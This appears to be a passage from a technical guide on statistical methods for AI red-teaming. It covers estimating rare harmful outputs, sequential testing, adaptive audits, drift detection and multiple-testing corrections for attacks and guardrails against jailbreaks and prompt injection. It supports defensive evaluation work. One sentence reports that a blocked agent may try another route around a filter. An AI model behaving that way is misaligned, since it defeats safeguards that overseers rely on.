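An agent's task often has natural stages. To steal a file, the agent might have to find a server, get a password, log in and copy the file out. Testers can start the agent at each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply those rates. Nazeri and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Højmark and colleagues on decomposition methods of this kind.

The product of the stage probabilities is correct only if each stage starts from the situations the agent would reach on its own. Suppose 10% of the agent's routes to the password leave it well placed, with a 90% chance of logging in, and the other 90% leave it with a 1% chance. The true probability for that stage is 9.9%. Testers may measure 90% if they start every run from a tidy state prepared by hand, but they will measure 1% if they start from one of the poor states. These errors multiply across stages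 when the estimates are combined.

Fixed milestones can also make the estimate too low by leaving out other routes. An agent that finds an unprotected backup of the file never needs the password, so a product of stage probabilities that includes the password stage misses this route. To avoid both problems, testers can save the agent's own intermediate states, continue from a random sample of them, and count every successful run regardless of its route. This requires an environment that they can save and restore exactly.

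### How to score an estimator

Before relying on any of these methods, testers would want to know which is the most accurate. The answer depends on how they weigh underestimates against overestimates. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

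Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark without that adjustment. Their penalty is

∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

A small positive ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. With α = 1.5, the penalty is about the same for estimates ten times too low and ten times too high, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. The paper also adds a splitting method that works on the model's internal activations. Its score is the gap between the target token and the model's top choice, which narrows gradually even when the target is far from being the top choice.

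Without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting matched or beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

Even so, an estimate isn't an upper bound just because its method tended to overestimate in past tests. The splitting method's estimates sometimes fell far below the true probability, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the distribution they had fitted to the activations. They describe the method's results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The benchmark is also weak evidence about harmful conversations, since it uses tiny models, random text and single tokens.

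### Exact lower bounds from the generation tree

The possible responses to a fixed prompt form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch, so a tester who finds some harmful responses can add their probabilities. If two different harmful responses have probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the elicitation probability is at least 4 in 10 million. This bound has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

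Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible responses for branches that are both probable and likely to turn harmful, using the model's internal activations to guide the search. If the activations are a poor guide, the resulting lower bound on the probability of a harmful response is looser but still valid. They also assume that a response stays harmful once it becomes harmful, so they can count every continuation of a harmful opening as harmful without exploring it.

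On one weapons-related prompt, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best lower bound on the failure probability for Llama 3.2 3B was about 6 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no failures and gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. For Phi-4 on a related prompt, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. This bound proves that a failure is possible, but it is too low to matter in practice, even at a billion queries a day.

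The graders in most of these experiments were simple keyword lists, for which the assumption about continuations holds. It may not hold for a grader that accepts a response that starts badly and then corrects itself. The bounds also apply only to the decoding settings used in the search, which considered just the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. The method gives no useful upper bound, because that would require adding up the probabilities of nearly all the safe responses, and there are far too many.

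### Checking an estimate

The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size of the failures:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Ninety failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 90. In the example with lists and stories, a run that includes one harmful story has an effective sample size of about 1, because that one trial dominates the estimate. But in the 93% of runs with no harmful stories, the effective sample size is about 90 and gives no sign of a problem. A low value is a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high value doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure. The same is true of the share of trials that fail.

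Other checks use information from outside the run:

- *Weigh known failures.* Testers can take failures found by other means, such as manual red-teaming or incident reports, and calculate their weights. In the example, a harmful story has 5,000 times the weight of a harmful list, which shows that the proposal rarely produces stories.
- *Compare with plain samples.* If the estimate is 2 in 100,000 but 10,000 plain samples contain three failures, the estimate is almost certainly too low. The chance of three or more failures at that rate is about 0.1%.
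- *Use a second method or proposal.* In the first row of the table of coding tasks, extrapolation gave an answer 100 times higher than importance sampling did on the same samples. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two methods that share samples can both miss the same failures.
- *Rehearse on a more common failure.* If a similar failure occurs 1% of the time, testers can measure it directly, repeat the rare-event estimate many times, and count how often its interval contains the measured rate.

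Many of these methods are unavailable to outside testers, who often see only a model's outputs.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with the exact bound | Outputs | Confidence bounds |
| Importance sampling on prompt templates (Kim) | Outputs and a known prompt distribution | Estimate |
| Importance sampling from an altered model (Angell) | Model weights | Estimate |
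| Extrapolation between two versions (Reichherzer) | Token probabilities of both versions | Estimate |
| Splitting of partial responses (Liu) | Ability to continue partial responses, and internal activations for the best version | Estimate |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar) | Model weights and activations | Estimate |
| Search of the generation tree (Nazeri) | Token probabilities, and activations to guide the search | Exact lower bound |

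Only plain sampling gives an upper bound that holds whatever kinds of failure exist. Importance sampling needs an assumption about what its proposal misses. With 900 trials and defensive mixing that draws 10% of them from the original distribution, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failures that the rest of the proposal never produces is about 3.3%, compared with 0.33% if all 900 came from the original distribution. A red team that estimates a rate of 1 in a million should therefore also report the exact bound from its plain samples, even if that bound is hundreds of times higher.

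## Testing continuously and stopping early

Red teams rarely wait for the planned number of trials before looking at the results. They check a dashboard every day, stop when the results look good, or fix something after a failure and start again. The exact bound assumes that the team chooses the number of trials in advance and looks at the results only once. Each extra look adds another chance of a false result.

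Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect for medical trials in 1969. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) tabulates the false positive rate when two equally good treatments are tested repeatedly at the 5% level as patients accumulate. The rate is 14% with five looks, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100, and a false positive is certain with unlimited looks. Hait's *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulates the same mistake with two equally good AI systems. Stopping as soon as an ordinary 95% interval lay above zero gave a false winner in 16.4% of runs, compared with 2.5% for a single look.

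### Rerunning until the model passes

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 299 trials. If the red team reruns the test with fresh trials whenever the model fails it, the chance of at least one pass in 14 runs is 1 − 0.9505¹⁴, or 51%.

Reruns also take relatively few trials, because each run can stop at its first failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, a team that restarts its count after every failure will need about 1,900 trials on average to get 299 clean ones in a row. Those trials would include about 19 failures, none of them in the run that the team reports.

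Teams usually change something between runs, such as a line in the system prompt. If the change worked, the next run is a fair test of a new system. But a team that made 13 useless changes would still have the same 51% chance of a pass, so readers need to see every run, including the failed ones.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a look after every trial. The tester chooses two failure rates, p₀ (too high) and p₁ (acceptable), and tracks how much better p₁ explains the results. After k failures in n trials, the ratio is

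E = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If α is the allowed chance of passing a bad model and β the allowed chance of rejecting a good one, the test accepts p₁ when E reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts p₀ when E falls to β/(1 − α). When α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose p₀ is 0.1% and p₁ is 0.05%. A fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 31,400 trials and allows up to 22 failures. Wald's test takes roughly 17,000 trials on average for a model that fails 0.05% of the time and 15,000 for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

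The test has no maximum length. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes its wartime use in checking factory production and suggests that it never became common in medicine because a trial may never end when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. With independent trials and two thresholds, the test does end eventually, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take or how much it will cost.

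### Planned looks

Group-sequential designs allow a few scheduled looks at the data while keeping the overall error rate at 5%. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's uses the same critical value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is stricter at the early ones. A kidney-treatment trial described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* used O'Brien and Fleming's version, with three looks at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two early looks raised the required number of patients only from 546 to 560.

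A red team can use a similar plan to test the claim that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time. The model passes after 4,000 trials if there are no failures, or after 8,200 if there are at most three in total. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 1.8% chance of passing at the first look and a 3.0% chance of passing at the second, for a total of 4.8%. A model with a rate of 0.01% passes 99% of the time, usually at the first look. The team can stop early if the model passes at the first look, but it can't add a third look if the model doesn't pass at the second.

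### E-processes

An *e-process* allows looks at any time, without a schedule. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis tested, whenever one stops. Ville's inequality then limits how often the evidence can mislead:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

At a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20. Brannath and Fischer (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that Wald's ratio is an e-process if the tester drops the lower threshold.

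The guarantee works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 0.1% or more. The team starts with a stake of 1. With p₁ = 0.05%, each clean trial multiplies the stake by 0.9995/0.999, a gain of about 0.05%, and each failure halves it. On average, the stake stays the same if the true rate is exactly 0.1% and shrinks if the rate is higher. A 20-fold gain is therefore unlikely unless the rate is below 0.1%.

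If no trial fails, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 after ln 20 / ln(0.9995/0.999), or about 5,990 trials. Each failure adds about 1,390 more. The table compares these counts with those from the exact bound.

| Failures | Trials needed, looking at any time | Trials needed, one planned look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 7,370 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 8,760 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 12,920 | 10,510 |
| 10 | 19,850 | 16,960 |

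The stake takes about 6,950 trials on average to reach 20 if the model's true rate is 0.01%, and about 19,500 if it is 0.05%. If the rate is between about 0.072% and 0.1%, the stake shrinks on average and may never reach 20, even though the claim is true. Reaching 20 is evidence only that the rate is below 0.1%, not that it is 0.05%.

With p₁ = 0, each clean trial multiplies the stake by 1/0.999, so the stake reaches 20 after 2,995 clean trials. But failure is impossible when p₁ = 0, so a single failure reduces the stake to zero, and later clean trials cannot restore it. This makes the test equivalent to the ordinary clean-run test. Starting again with a new stake after a failure is the same as rerunning the test until the model passes.

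A team can also split its stake, for example by putting half on p₁ = 0 and half on p₁ = 0.05%. A stream with no failures then reaches 20 after about 3,530 trials, and a stream with one failure reaches it after about 8,760. The team may also change its bets between trials based on earlier results, as long as it sets each bet before seeing that trial's result.

Brannath and Fischer describe another advantage, optional continuation. If a team runs out of money with its evidence at 12, a second team can continue from 12 with new trials on the same system. They also show that e-processes and the flexible designs used in clinical trials can each be rewritten as the other. Clinical designs are usually built to use the whole 5% error allowance, while e-processes often leave some unused in exchange for more freedom to continue.

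### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability, however often one looks. One way to build it is to run a separate e-process against every candidate failure rate and keep the rates whose evidence has never reached 20. If each bet against a rate p uses p/2 as the alternative, the upper limit after k failures in n trials is approximately

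(6.0 + 1.39k) / n

For 3,000 clean trials this gives 0.2%, twice the limit from the rule of three. In return, the team can publish the limit every day, with at most a 5% chance that any published limit is below the true rate.

A poor choice of sequence can be far more expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval that extends on either side of the observed rate by

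√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

where δ is the allowed error. This width is the same whether failures are common or rare. After 3,000 clean trials the upper limit is 3.2%, and getting below 0.1% would take about 3.4 million. The formula is also slightly too narrow to hold forever when failures are common, because the error it allows for each doubling of n adds up to more than δ.

The choice of method depends mainly on how much the team can settle in advance.

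| Situation | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis after a set number of trials | Exact bound | No early stopping |
| A few scheduled reviews | Group-sequential test | No unplanned looks |
| Deciding between two rates, with a clear pass or fail | Wald's test | No maximum length |
| Unknown stopping time, or work that another team may continue | E-process | More trials |
| A limit that people can read at any time | Confidence sequence | A wider limit |

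All five still need a reliable grader and independent trials, so 100 responses to one prompt should update the evidence only once.

### Choosing what to test next

Sequential testing also lets a team choose its next prompt based on earlier results. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) did this to measure a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative and built intervals that remain valid even if the predictions are wrong.

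No selection rule was best in all their simulations, and picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. A rule that rarely picks certain questions has to give large weights to the results from those questions, which forces the team to make smaller bets. Random selection is therefore a sensible default for a red team with a fixed list of prompts. In one set of simulations, the intervals were 5 to 15 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful for rare failures.

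The number of separate guarantees matters much more. Hait replayed published results to compare two language models on questions from 57 school and university subjects. Pooling the results showed which model was better on an overall mix of subjects after a median of 305 questions. A method that kept a separate valid interval for each subject needed about 24,000 to 30,000 questions, depending on the mix.

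Hait warns against treating this as a general comparison of pooled and stratified testing. The separate intervals were a deliberately conservative way to reach one overall conclusion, and sharper methods sample by subject and combine the evidence. Showing that the same model was better on all three prespecified subject mixes took a median of 285 questions, compared with about 200 for a single mix.

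For a red team, pooling is enough if the claim concerns one stated mixture of attacks, but it can hide an attack family that succeeds much more often than the rest. A family that makes up 1% of the mixture and succeeds 8% of the time adds only 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Showing that each of 57 families has a success rate below 0.1% takes at least 171,000 trials with no successful attack, before correcting for making 57 claims.

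### Adaptive audits

A human auditor doesn't sample from a fixed mixture. After seeing a wrong answer about chemistry, the auditor asks more chemistry questions and stops when the pattern is clear. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the total, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

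- *The model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- *The auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and keep testing it from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. Evidence of a failure mode can build up from the first case. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before case m, because the auditor might still find a failure mode in the remaining cases.

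A pass shows only that the auditor wasn't testing failing groups all the time after the budget ran out, which may be because the auditor looked in the wrong places. Concluding that no failure mode exists requires assuming a strong auditor, whose choices eventually settle on a failing group whenever there is one. Even then, the two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit.

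The first experiment simulated systems that answered 448 difficult science questions, some of them with a weakness in chemistry. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor who was told exactly where the weakness was could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. When the auditor had to find the weakness, the most powerful test estimated the weakness's size during the audit and allowed for a late discovery. Auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed the flawed systems. These passes were statistically correct because the auditors had not found the weakness.

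The second experiment audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the failure mode with fewer cases than every other auditor except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

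These audits were quick because failures were common. With a threshold of 85% correct and an alternative of 50%, each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, so three in a row are enough. Finding a bad group can be even faster when the threshold is a 0.1% rate of harmful answers. Against an alternative of 5%, one failure in the first 19 trials is enough. But passing a group is slow. With an alternative of 0.05%, it takes about 5,990 clean trials, which is more than the budget allows.

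Results from an adaptive search also do not indicate the overall failure rate. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming method in which each test helps determine the next, found more failures than replaying a fixed list, but the paper's conclusion says that the results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment."

### Stopping the search for new kinds of failure

Teams that repair failures as they find them may care more about the kinds they haven't seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence sequence for the probability that the next session contains a new kind of failure. New kinds are common early in testing and would ruin a bet that started with the first session, so the method spreads its stake over many possible starting times.

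Li and colleagues tested the method by resampling 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With perfect labels, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that used an automated grader and randomly chosen audits needed only 896 correct labels, but it took 8,943 sessions. The result also depends on how finely the team sorts failures, because broader categories leave fewer kinds to discover.

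The proof assumes that the chance of finding a new kind of failure never rises as testing continues. Li and colleagues note that if a failure probability could change arbitrarily between trials, past trials would give no information about the next one. Carrying evidence across model updates runs into this problem.

### When the system changes

Suppose a model has passed 5,000 clean trials, and the evidence against a failure rate of 0.1% stands at 12.2. The developer then changes the system prompt, and the red team continues the count. After another 987 clean trials, the evidence reaches 20 and the team declares the new version safe. If the change had raised the failure rate to 0.2%, the new version would have a 14% chance of passing all 987 trials. The 5% guarantee no longer holds, because most of the evidence comes from trials of the old version.

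After a change to the model, system prompt, tools or safeguards, the default should therefore be to restart the evidence at 1. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reopening only the parts of the argument that the change affects. Claims about outputs need new evidence after a material change, but definitions of harm and scoring rules can often be reused.

Pooling trials is reasonable in a few cases:

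- Several teams tested the same system on the same population and reported all their runs.
- The claim concerns an average over several versions, weighted by how much each was used.
- The change can't have affected the outcomes, for example because it only altered the logging.

An earlier upper bound on the failure rate sometimes still applies even though the old and new trials can't be pooled. For example, a new filter that can only replace answers with refusals can't raise the failure rate on single requests. This reasoning is less safe for agents, because a blocked agent may try another route, as OpenAI observed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

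Another approach is to measure how much has changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a persistent set of requests and a fresh one, and defines drift as the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. If the outcomes are "failure" and "no failure", then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + drift

This holds only if both terms refer to the same population of requests. It also saves few trials when failures are rare, since showing that drift is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no changed outcomes, as many as a new clean-run test would need. A nondeterministic model can also give different outcomes without an update. The comparison is more useful for finding requests that need inspection.

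Assessors can instead include prior evidence through a Bayesian analysis, if they can justify how similar the versions are. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with the assessors' stated beliefs. Researchers have applied it to systems that replace older ones.

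### Detecting unannounced changes

A provider may update a model without telling its customers, or the requests to a service may change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a current model with a certified earlier version. Both models answer the same prompts, a scoring program rates the answers, and a small neural network learns to distinguish the two sets of scores. The test bets on the network's next predictions and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. A tolerance setting lets it ignore small differences.

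Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and checked whether the test detected the change in toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, it detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered copies. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. The test requires continued access to the certified version, and an alarm shows that behaviour has changed but not whether it has become worse.

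For a live service, the change could come at any time. A bet that began on the first day may have lost nearly all its stake by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, provide a general framework that combines bets starting at different times. One version, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, adds a new stake of 1 before each trial:

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × R_t

Here R_t is the factor by which the latest trial multiplies each stake, and M starts at 0. The CUSUM version keeps only the largest of the separate bets.

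The threshold means something different here than in an e-process. A threshold of 20 guarantees only that the average number of trials before a false alarm is at least 20, which would be useless for a busy service. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 trials, the team has to set the threshold at 100,000.

Suppose the normal failure rate is 0.1% and the team is watching for a rise to 1%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 10, and each clean trial reduces it by 0.9%. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM detector with a threshold of 100,000 would need 800 to 900 trials, including eight or nine failures, to detect the rise. If the rate only doubled to 0.2%, a detector designed for that change would need about 30,000 trials, including about 60 failures.

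Monitoring the text itself can reveal a change sooner. The adaptive detectors in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) keep revising their estimate of what has changed and compare new data with a calibration set from before the change. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, they found shifts faster than fixed detectors with the same false alarm rate.

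The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments. A set that small can't establish a normal failure rate of 0.1%, but it can help detect changes in topics or writing style, which may be an early sign that the old bound no longer applies. After any alarm, the team needs fresh trials on the current system and requests.

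## Testing many attacks, harms and model versions

A red team may test every new version of a model with 200 attacks across 20 kinds of harm. Even if each test has only a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows quickly with the number of tests.

Suppose a developer compares a new version with the old one in 20 harm categories, testing each at the 5% level. If the versions are equally safe and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running many tests can also create false assurance. If 20 candidate safeguards are all too weak and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the developer has a 64% chance of being able to report at least one pass. The same problem arises when a team reruns a test until the model passes.

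The chance of finding at least one false difference is lower when the tests share data, because their errors tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

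### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. Testers reject the hypothesis when the p-value is small. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis in a stated set of tests, called the family. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient measure, the *false discovery rate*. It is the expected share of rejections that are mistaken, counted as zero if there are no rejections.

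When a test is meant to support a safety guarantee, the null hypothesis is that a category's failure rate is too high, so rejecting it by mistake gives false assurance. A mistaken rejection is a false alarm in triage of suspected failures, because the null hypothesis there is that nothing is wrong.

Three procedures are in common use for m tests:

- *Bonferroni* rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × α/m = α, however closely related the tests are.
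- *Holm* sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/m, α/(m − 1), α/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. It controls the family-wise error rate under the same conditions as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses.
- *Benjamini–Hochberg* finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × q/m and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the tests are independent or positively related.

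Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial with 15 comparisons of two heart-attack treatments. The table shows the five smallest p-values and their limits at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
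| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Bonferroni and Holm reject three hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg also rejects the fourth, which concerned deaths in hospital. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is valid however the tests are related, divides the last column by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15, or about 3.3, and the fourth result is then no longer significant.

Holm's method has the greatest advantage over Bonferroni when many hypotheses are clearly false. In an example from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979), ten tests include four large effects and two moderate ones. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, while Holm's method does so 57% of the time.

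A safety guarantee requires controlling the family-wise error rate, because one unsafe category makes the claim false. If a developer used Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to declare 1,000 combinations of attack and harm safe, about 50 could be unsafe even if the procedure worked as intended. Including easy tests also loosens the procedure's p-value thresholds. If 90 of 100 categories pass by a wide margin, the threshold for the next-smallest p-value is 91 × 0.05/100, or 0.0455, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

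For triage, controlling the false discovery rate is better than using Bonferroni. At q = 10%, on average at most a tenth of the suspected failures sent to engineers will be false alarms, and the team will miss fewer real failures.

### Deciding which tests form a family

All these limits depend on m, so the team has to define the family before seeing results. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), seven of eight comparisons remained significant after correction, but the paper discloses that the researchers chose those eight after the results were available. The correction therefore doesn't account for other comparisons they might have chosen.

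A large family of tests also makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 categories, the Bonferroni correction flags a regression only if its p-value is 0.25% or less, so a developer could hide a regression by adding irrelevant tests. As *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* points out, a result that is not significant after correction does not show that there is no difference.

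### Bounds for many harms at once

For clean runs, the correction is cheap. With m categories, n trials in each and no failures, the Bonferroni version of the exact bound is

1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n), or about ln(20m)/n

| Categories | Approximate bound | Bound with 3,000 trials per category | Trials per category for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/n | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 20 | 6/n | 0.20% | 5,989 |
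| 1,000 | 10/n | 0.33% | 9,899 |

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories, but bounding 20 categories at 0.1% each still takes about 120,000 trials in total. Holm's method doesn't help because, as Holm notes, it can't produce tighter confidence limits than Bonferroni's.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák's correction for simultaneous intervals from fewer than 100 samples, which replaces Bonferroni's α/m with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For 20 clean categories, this lowers the bound by only 0.4%. The usual justification for Šidák's correction assumes independent tests, so Bonferroni is the safer default when categories share prompts or a grader.

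The developer can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as it does so in advance. If it gives 4% to biological weapons and splits the other 1% evenly among 19 categories, the bound is 3.2/n for biological weapons and 7.5/n for each of the others.

A developer who needs only an upper bound for the worst category can skip the correction and report the largest of the 20 ordinary bounds. That bound is too low only if the ordinary bound for the worst category is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed when the developer wants all 20 bounds to hold at once, or reports only the categories with the best results.

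### The best of 200 attacks

Suppose a red team tries 200 attacks 100 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 1%. A given attack has a 1.8% chance of succeeding four or more times. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 1 − 0.982²⁰⁰, or about 97%. On average, the highest observed success rate will be 4.6%. About 73 attacks will fail in all 100 tries, although their true success rate is also 1%.

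The exact 95% confidence interval for four successes in 100 attempts is 1.1% to 9.9%. This excludes the true rate, so the ordinary interval doesn't reveal the problem. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 attacks, the team would need seven successes in 100 attempts to conclude that an attack succeeds more than 1% of the time.

A better remedy is to retest the most promising attacks on fresh samples and report only the new results. The team might retest every attack that succeeded at least three times. About 16 of the 1% attacks would qualify by luck, while an attack with a true rate of 5% would have an 88% chance of qualifying. In 1,000 fresh trials of each, the 1% attacks would succeed about 10 times and the 5% attack about 50 times. The team would need to correct only for the attacks it retested. It shouldn't pool the old and new trials, because the old ones helped select the attack, so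 including them would inflate its estimated rate.

If the claim covers a population of harmful requests, the retest needs new requests as well as new responses. Otherwise, an attack that happens to suit the original requests will look just as strong the second time.

New samples also don't correct a grader that consistently marks an attack's harmless output as harmful, so people still need to review the reported successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the evaluation procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% when a language model graded the answers.

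### Certifying the best of several safeguards

Selection causes the opposite error when a developer chooses the safeguard with the fewest failures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* deals with this for a guardrail that blocks or allows messages according to a system prompt. The aim is to miss no more than a set share of attacks while letting through as many harmless messages as possible. The simpler of its two methods has four steps:

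1. Write 20 candidate prompts using only training data.
2. Test them all on the same separate set of labelled attacks, and compute the exact upper bound on each miss rate with an error allowance of 10%/20, or 0.5%.
3. Discard every prompt whose bound is above the target.
4. From the rest, choose the one that lets through the most harmless messages.

The certificate remains valid because of the union bound, the inequality behind Bonferroni:

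P(at least one of the 20 bounds is too low) ≤ 20 × 0.5% = 10%

With at least 90% probability, all 20 bounds hold at once, so the chosen prompt's bound also holds, however the developer chose the prompt.

The correction matters most when data are scarce. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification. To be certified at a miss rate of at most 10%, a single prompt chosen in advance could miss nine of them, but a prompt from a pool of 20 could miss only five. For prompt injection, the method certified nothing on four of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and target.

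The developer could instead use half the data to choose a prompt and the other half to test only that one. At 95% confidence, a clean run on n/2 attacks gives a bound of 3/(n/2), or 6/n, which is the same as the corrected bound for 20 candidates tested on all n attacks. With more than 20 candidates, splitting the data gives a tighter bound, but if the chosen prompt fails, the developer has no certified alternative.

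The union bound doesn't cover cases where a developer sees the certification results, rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the same attacks. The paper's second method, CRISP, allows such rewriting but limits how much the developer learns from each check. A routine first computes a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the target. Otherwise, it computes a second bound on the protected attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the routine releases only the training bound. If not, it releases a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 cases.

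In 100 repetitions, each with a new split of the data, CRISP certified 99 prompts, and all 99 met their targets on held-out test data. This is a weak test of the 90% guarantee, because the average miss rates were 9% and 15%, far below the targets of 20% and 30%. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked message.

### Tests that keep coming

A red team that tests new attacks every week doesn't know the final value of m, so it can't divide the error allowance by m. It can instead give test number t a share γ_t of the allowance, where the shares add up to at most 1. One choice is γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

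To guarantee that the chance of ever making an error is at most α, the team tests each hypothesis at level α × γ_t. If a developer certifies every new model version this way, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no failures is about 3.7/n for the first version, 7.7/n for the tenth and 10.8/n for the fiftieth.

For triage, a procedure called LOND raises the limit as discoveries accumulate. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced it, along with a related procedure called LORD. If D is the number of earlier discoveries, the level for test t is

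α_t = α × γ_t × (D + 1)

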